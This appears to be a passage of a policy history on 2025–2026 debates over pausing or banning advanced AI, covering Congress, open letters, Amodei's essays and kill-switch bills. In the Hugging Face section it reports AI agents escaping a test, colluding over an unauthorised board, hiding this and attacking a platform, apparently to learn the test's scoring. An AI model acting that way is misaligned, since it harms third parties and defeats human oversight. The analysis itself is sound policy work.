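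In 2025 Congress debated a moratorium on state AI regulation, rather than on AI itself. Republicans put the ten-year ban into a large budget bill, with support from White House advisers and companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported that opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

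Few of those 99 senators voted as they did because of extinction risk. Blackburn was worried about children's safety and privacy, and her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. But the vote left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risks too. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed, which requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. In December, Trump tried again to block state regulation, this time with an executive order.

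### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed case for a low risk came from outside government. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in 2024 that officials should ignore estimates of extinction risk. In April 2025, they described the future they expected in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor.

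Much of their argument is about speed. New methods can appear suddenly, but they change the economy only after people turn them into products and reorganise their work around them. Electric dynamos were widespread for decades before they raised productivity much, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but then missed two thirds of cases.

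Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow process to catch dangerous systems. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. But a deceptive system might pass such tests by behaving well until it had power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add further safeguards in case that fails. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, but do not use the term to rule it out.

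They present all this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. A median reveals little about the worst outcomes, so someone could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still see a 10% chance of disaster. They partly address this in their policy argument by looking for measures that would help even if their expectation proved wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They say governments should fund research on risks, require transparency and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders such as software developers use AI. They hope people with very different views of the danger can agree on these measures. More cautiously, they would also promote competition and openly published models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

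They reject what they call nonproliferation, any attempt to limit who has powerful AI, whether through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They believe drastic restrictions would increase risk, making r, the share of the risk a policy removes, negative. They argue that if a handful of companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff could study the models closely enough for some kinds of safety research. Officials who relied on keeping AI scarce would also neglect other defences, so a single leak could do more damage.

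Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open models too. Eventually it might also have to approve each release or restrict where researchers may travel.

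The main reply is that AI will soon stop behaving like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. The economic record so far fits the slower view. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to unemployment below 5% and average economic growth in the United States. But this evidence is barely relevant to the risk of catastrophe. As they acknowledge, an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for companies to reorganise, and an AI system acting on its own would not have to wait either.

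### A book and a call for red lines

Outside government, demands were getting stronger. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the argument of Yudkowsky's TIME article to general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, only for people to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly unplanned goals would have little reason to leave humans the resources they need, and that humans would lose any conflict with it.

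The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. They are nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, but they think governments can still prevent that. A reader who accepted everything in the book and expected governments to act could therefore have quite a low p(doom). The halt the book proposes would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring, a tighter limit than the one in the draft agreement Soares's institute published two months later.

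Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends heavily on their claim that researchers will get only one real attempt. If weaker systems fail first in ways that reveal the problem, developers could learn from those failures, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to kill everyone is a poor guide to how a system capable of it would behave.

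On 22 September the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. The call left the choice of limits to governments, though its organisers offered examples such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Someone who thought extinction impossible could support several of these limits, so the call depended much less than the book on a high probability of extinction.

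A year later, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

### Two conditions in place of a probability

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it.

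The statement appeared on 22 October 2025. The institute's list of open letters dates it a month earlier, but its newsletter and contemporary press reports, such as Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, give October. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the total had reached almost 65,000 by the time of that month's newsletter. A copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. A version of the list of open letters from after March 2026 shows 134,015, more than four times as many as signed the pause letter. The two totals probably come from different dates.

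The sentence contains no estimate of the risk, but anyone applying it would need one, because scientists would have to decide how small a risk counts as safe. They would also have to decide what counts as a consensus, which depends on the spread of opinions as well as their average. Suppose "safely" means a risk below 1%. If 100 experts all put the risk at 2%, none of them thinks superintelligence is safe. If 90 put it at zero and ten put it at 20%, the average is still 2%, but 90 of them think it is safe. An official using the decision rule could treat the two panels alike, but under the statement the ban would stay in place with the first panel and might be lifted with the second.

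The statement's condition for lifting the ban was not met in 2025 on any plausible reading, because AI researchers still disagreed widely about the danger. That disagreement gives an official weighing costs and benefits a reason to look for more evidence, but under the statement it is enough to keep the ban in place. The evidence may be hard to get, because researchers would have to study weaker systems to reach agreement about one that nobody is allowed to build.

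Public support is a separate requirement. Voters who feared for their jobs or disliked the idea could refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence. The statement does not specify which public must agree or how to measure its support, though the institute released a poll the same day in which 64% of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement.

Even the signatories described the demand in different ways. In the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in the same document that experts want to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions fit the text, because the proposal would work like a licensing rule if scientists could meet its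 conditions within a few years and like a permanent ban if they never could.

### Who signed, and why a pause had drawn a different crowd

The political range of the signatories was much wider than in 2023. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, two American evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But most of the political figures the institute highlighted had left office and would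 not have to vote on a ban.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which did not require them to do anything. None of the leaders of those three companies, Meta or xAI signed the 2025 call for a ban, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, though an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, did. By then, superintelligence was a stated goal of several of these companies.

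The wording explains part of this change. The 2023 letter would have halted work that companies were already doing, and many people who liked their products had reason to object. A ban on superintelligence would not take away anything people already use. The statement opens by praising AI tools, and several signatories made the same distinction. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, wanted companies to develop AI tools "rapidly" to cure diseases but called it immoral to build machines smarter than people. Someone with that moral objection has little reason to support a six-month pause, after which companies could resume, but can support a ban that lasts until the public agrees.

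People can also disagree about how long a pause should last, and Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought six months was far too short. The statement avoids this dispute by setting conditions for lifting the ban instead of an end date. People who expect safety research to take five years can sign alongside people who expect it to take fifty, just as people with very different estimates of p can. The wording is probably not the whole explanation, since by 2025 far more people had used AI and politicians had become familiar with the issue.

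### Definitions, enforcement and lost benefits

Critics could fairly ask what the statement would ban. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch announcement lowers the threshold to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which AI might do years earlier. Nolan set a much higher one, describing superintelligence as AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity combined. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept incoherent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a similar objection from Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of.

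A vague concept is very hard to write into law, but its vagueness is a weak reason to dismiss a danger. Lawmakers could also ban specific capabilities. In March 2026 another broad coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A regulator could test for some of these. To restrict general intelligence, a regulator would have to act before knowing what a training run will produce, and would probably use a proxy such as training compute.

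The statement contains no such proxy. It names no government, inspector or penalty, and has no provision for a country that refuses to join. These omissions helped it attract signatures, because people could endorse the goal without accepting the inspections or military threats that others considered necessary. A few weeks later, the 2025 draft agreement supplied much of the missing detail, including interviews with scientists and a ban on some research. Those provisions suggest that Kapoor and Narayanan are right to expect controls to spread well beyond the largest companies, at least if governments intend to enforce a ban for long.

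The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the call, said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence, since people could get the benefits of AI from tools. This answers the objection about lost benefits only if tools can do nearly as much as superintelligence could. Many of the most useful tools are general-purpose models, so improving them may be hard to separate from working towards superintelligence.

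The economic losses from the ban also depend on how long its conditions take to meet. Under the assumptions most favourable to growth in Growiec and Prettner's model, it is worth delaying transformative AI by up to about eight years to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. If scientists needed twenty years to agree, the model's planner would reject a ban that delayed all the gains from transformative AI. The planner might still accept a ban on superintelligence alone, provided that lesser systems could supply most of the growth in the meantime.

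## Pauses and bans before the US Congress, 2026

In 2026, members of Congress moved the pause and the ban from open letters into bills, without any agreement on the size of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit and was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. It does not settle on a probability that people will lose control of AI and notes that experts disagree widely. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. A legislator who read it in the spring knew little more about that probability than the senators at Schumer's forum in 2023, but new evidence had appeared by the end of July.

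### Before the summer

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed to stop building new AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens by noting that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, cites the March 2023 letter's call for a government moratorium and quotes two chief executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Both conditions concern r, because a pause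 that rivals ignore removes little of the risk.

A halt to data centre construction would be an imperfect safeguard against extinction, since companies could keep training larger models in the data centres they already had. But it can attract people who have no view on extinction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon had already found common ground in opposing data centres.

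Other members were working on much milder laws. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that within a week Amodei asked for far stronger rules. He wanted leading models to face compulsory testing and audits, like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

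On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, under a law meant for another purpose, that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline for a time. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The administration had argued against AI restrictions for almost a year and a half, and its reason for acting did not depend on any view about extinction. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the episode showed how badly prepared the government was. Lieu wrote that it had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

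### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of one of its cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test, whereas Axios described them as looking for answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to each other that they were going against their instructions.

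OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The statement quotes some of the agents' messages, including "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Sanders's staff picked these from tens of thousands of messages, so they show that such messages existed but little about how common they were.

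Before the break-in, most of the argument about p had rested on theory, laboratory demonstrations and surveys of opinion. Now a leading company's models had done real damage outside the laboratory, against their instructions and in large numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, sceptics had said they would take the danger more seriously if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The break-in was close to what they had described but not the same, because escaping from a test environment is easier than surviving when people are determined to shut the AI down.

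How far such an incident should move someone's estimate depends on how much likelier it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If, for illustration, it were three times as likely, a person at 20% should move to about 43%, and a person at 0.12%, the sceptics' final median in that collaboration, to about 0.36%. Although they agree about what the incident means, their estimates are now about twice as far apart in percentage points. Shared evidence can therefore also widen a disagreement about policy. In the invented example in the first section, the worried person would switch from preferring a pause to preferring a treaty, while the sceptic would still see no reason to adopt even reporting rules.

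People also drew opposite lessons about r from the break-in. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early and visibly, while the damage is still small, and the break-in fits that expectation. Amodei took it as a warning about what comes next, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends in September 2027, which makes his forecast easier to check than most in this debate.

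### A switch, and a request for brakes

On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, could order developers to use that ability on a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that companies would also have to report incidents. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* put the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation.

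The sponsors did not need a p(doom) to make their case. In August, Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill within the year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Moran said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). A switch costs developers little if nobody has to use it, so C and the decision threshold are both low.

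Again, r is the doubtful quantity. For the switch to work, someone must notice the danger in time, the order must arrive in time, and the system must still be running only on computers that the developer can turn off. If each of these has a 70% chance, the switch works about a third of the time. OpenAI's two-week delay suggests that the chance of noticing in time may be lower. Some people have a high p(doom) because they expect a superintelligence to behave well until it is too strong to stop. They should think the switch nearly useless against that danger. The switch is more useful to people who mainly fear clumsy, visible failures like the one in July.

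On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. While the 2023 letter had asked companies to stop, the employees asked for a reliable way of slowing down, which is useful even to someone who would not use it yet. For example, someone who puts the risk at 2%, but sees a one-in-ten chance of learning within two years that it is really 15%, would reject a pause today and still want one to be possible by then.

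### Coxon's warning and the response in Congress

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him, Axios reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

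Coxon's sentence contains no probability, and "could" is true of any risk above zero. It also describes what developers believe rather than giving new evidence about AI. Some reports also changed its date. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) quoted him as saying "within a decade", which gives legislators more than twice as long to act as a deadline at the end of the decade. But a warning from someone who had just given up his shares was hard to dismiss as marketing, and it influenced Congress in a way that surveys of thousands of researchers had not.

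Dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley demanded details of the attack on Hugging Face. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Moran, the co-sponsor of the kill switch, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that "we need AI to flourish". A week later, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it.

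House leaders did very little. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. He gave no sign of wanting to regulate AI more broadly. Many Democrats talked about regulation as something for 2027, when they might have a majority.

The senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, whom Solender did not name, was unpersuaded by the warnings and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who arrive with such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. High estimates can frighten listeners, but they can also lead listeners to dismiss a warning, especially if they cannot check the estimate themselves.

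Even so, this lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, an idea that Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed and Lieu had raised privately with the House Democratic leadership. Such a committee would study the issue so the lawmaker's own staff would not have to. Some members objected that it would intrude on existing committees' territory, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided. None of the objections concerned the size of the risk. A committee that gathers information takes few resources, so it is worthwhile to almost anyone who is unsure of p, and even a confident sceptic would lose almost nothing by it.

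### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders had announced a stronger measure five days before Coxon's post. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on 23 September. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), they set out two restrictions:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
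- a temporary pause on advanced AI, until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

The agency would monitor leading systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop the development of superintelligence elsewhere.

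The definition is much wider than the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which described AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that includes human-level AI, and a prosecutor could argue that it includes some models already on sale. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Casar also pointed to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. A regulator can test for such abilities, which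 partly answers the complaint that superintelligence is too vague to ban. But researchers had already caught leading models deceiving people, so this ban might also cover existing products. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

The length of the pause is just as uncertain, because it ends only when a department that does not yet exist has finished its rules. An administration could end the pause early by writing weak rules if it opposed the law, or prolong it by writing no rules if it opposed the industry.

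Sanders and Casar gave no probability and argued from the summer's incidents and the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The companies had therefore accepted that some level of danger required a halt, and Sanders thought they had reached it because they were losing control of their own agents. This argument let him ask for a pause without defending a number. It gave weaker support to the permanent ban, since the companies had promised only to wait for better safeguards.

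Some supporters were more explicit about the risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, which implies a p(doom) of about 50% or more. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", a view he could hold even if his p(doom) were 5%.

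A permanent worldwide ban is close to the choice Growiec and Prettner modelled, in which the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. A supporter of the ban therefore needs either a high estimate of the risk or a low opinion of what superintelligence would add to people's lives. Sanders seems to hold at least the second view. He told the Associated Press that he did not think people really wanted machines that were smarter than them and could act independently of human control.

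Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They worried that r would be low or even negative if Chinese developers carried on. Sanders urged President Trump to discuss limits with President Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week, but the bill's American pause did not depend on a deal. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted a "more measured approach" and had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi.

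### The administration presses ahead

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, did dispute the danger itself. At a defence conference in the week of Coxon's post, he dismissed the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and of change, according to The Korea Daily, which cited Bloomberg. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, was then fighting the company in court over the label, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. This dispute is a reason for some caution about his view of Anthropic's employees, just as the company's coming share sale was a reason for caution about theirs, but it doesn't make him wrong about p.

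Trump objected on different grounds. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The same assumption drives the race in Tan's model. A president who believes it could accept a fairly high p(doom) and still refuse to slow down alone. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the day after Trump's speech, with the Sanders–Casar bill just out, technology chief executives urged the UN to act.

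On 29 September, six days after two legislators proposed to ban superintelligence, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). He had complained at the UN that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

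The accord is closer to the voluntary principles of 2022 than to anything in the pause letters, though it calls for more detailed checks than those principles did. An official could support either the accord or the principles at almost any estimate of the risk. California preferred mandatory rules, and that month, with OpenAI's support, it enacted rules for the independent auditors who evaluate AI products.

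### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei had declined to sign the pause letter in 2023, although he later put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10–25%. His September essay explains why he now wanted to go slower. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he writes, because models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. By 2026 the models were an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how AI goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

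In the decision rule, this is mainly a claim that r had risen, because the same pause removes more risk when researchers have something useful to study during it. Amodei also thought the danger was arriving faster, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. But his explanation shows how a person can oppose a pause one year and favour a slowdown three years later without changing p.

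Amodei's first plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. On 30 November he added an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to hold back risky training. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

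Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Stuart Russell had told Schumer's forum much the same thing. Unlike Russell, Amodei concludes that careful companies can make the risk "very small". He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

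*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause the 2023 letter had asked for, but Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

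The proposed wait would delay a company by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the older model as without AI, and would go three times as fast with the new one. A 90-day wait then sets the next model back by 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back by less than five. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set the next one back by 72 days. The rule would therefore most restrain the sudden jumps that Amodei fears.

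A 30-day delay can be justified without a high-end risk estimate. In Growiec and Prettner's model, under the assumptions most favourable to growth, such a delay is worthwhile if it lowers an immediate extinction risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that the delay removes a tenth of it, while a hundredth would be enough for someone who puts it at 10%. The power to block training could cause much greater economic losses, depending on how often officials used it.

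| Option | Estimate of risk from its backers | Is a high-end estimate necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | None; Lieu points to hacks that have already happened | No |
| Select committee | None; one supporter thinks Coxon is wrong | No |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI | None from the sponsors; one supporter thinks catastrophe the most likely outcome | For the permanent ban, yes, unless superintelligence would add little to people's lives |
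| Amodei's plan | 10–25% from Amodei, who denies that the risk is fixed | Not for testing or a short wait; perhaps for frequent bans on training |

### Objections to a slowdown led by the companies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported the next day that the plan had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some force, because a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic less than its competitors, and a limit on the rate of progress tends to keep the leading company in front. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, so it had new investors to please.

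Two parts of the plan count against the charge. Amodei wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with it, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company trying to write its own rules would more likely ask for one weak national standard and protection from liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both of Amodei's positions, but he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company speeds up the race by competing to lead it.

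On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law normally treats a promise between rivals to hold back their products as a harm to buyers, whatever the motive. The improvements buyers would lose are part of C, and the subscribers were asking a court to count them. Similar speeches by executives do not by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit gives companies a reason to avoid even discussing a joint pause unless the government protects them. Amodei had already asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, whereas Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

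The suit also complicates an argument critics have made against regulation since 2023, that worried executives should slow down by themselves if they believe their own warnings. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did for six weeks, but a slowdown large enough to matter probably has to include its rivals, and they may not be free to agree on one unless the law changes.

### The midterm elections and a Chinese warning

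Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the issue had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, and groups that favour safety rules did well.

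These results matter more for what Congress can do than as evidence of what voters think about extinction, since hardly any candidate ran on the issue. The unnamed lawmaker's party will now choose the committee chairs, and Jeffries will be able to create the select committee if he wants it. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The Sanders–Casar bill looks far from either. Lieu and Moran's bill has better prospects because it has a sponsor from each party and would affect only models that misbehave.

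China's likely conduct remained the most common reason for refusing to slow down. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a relevant essay. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

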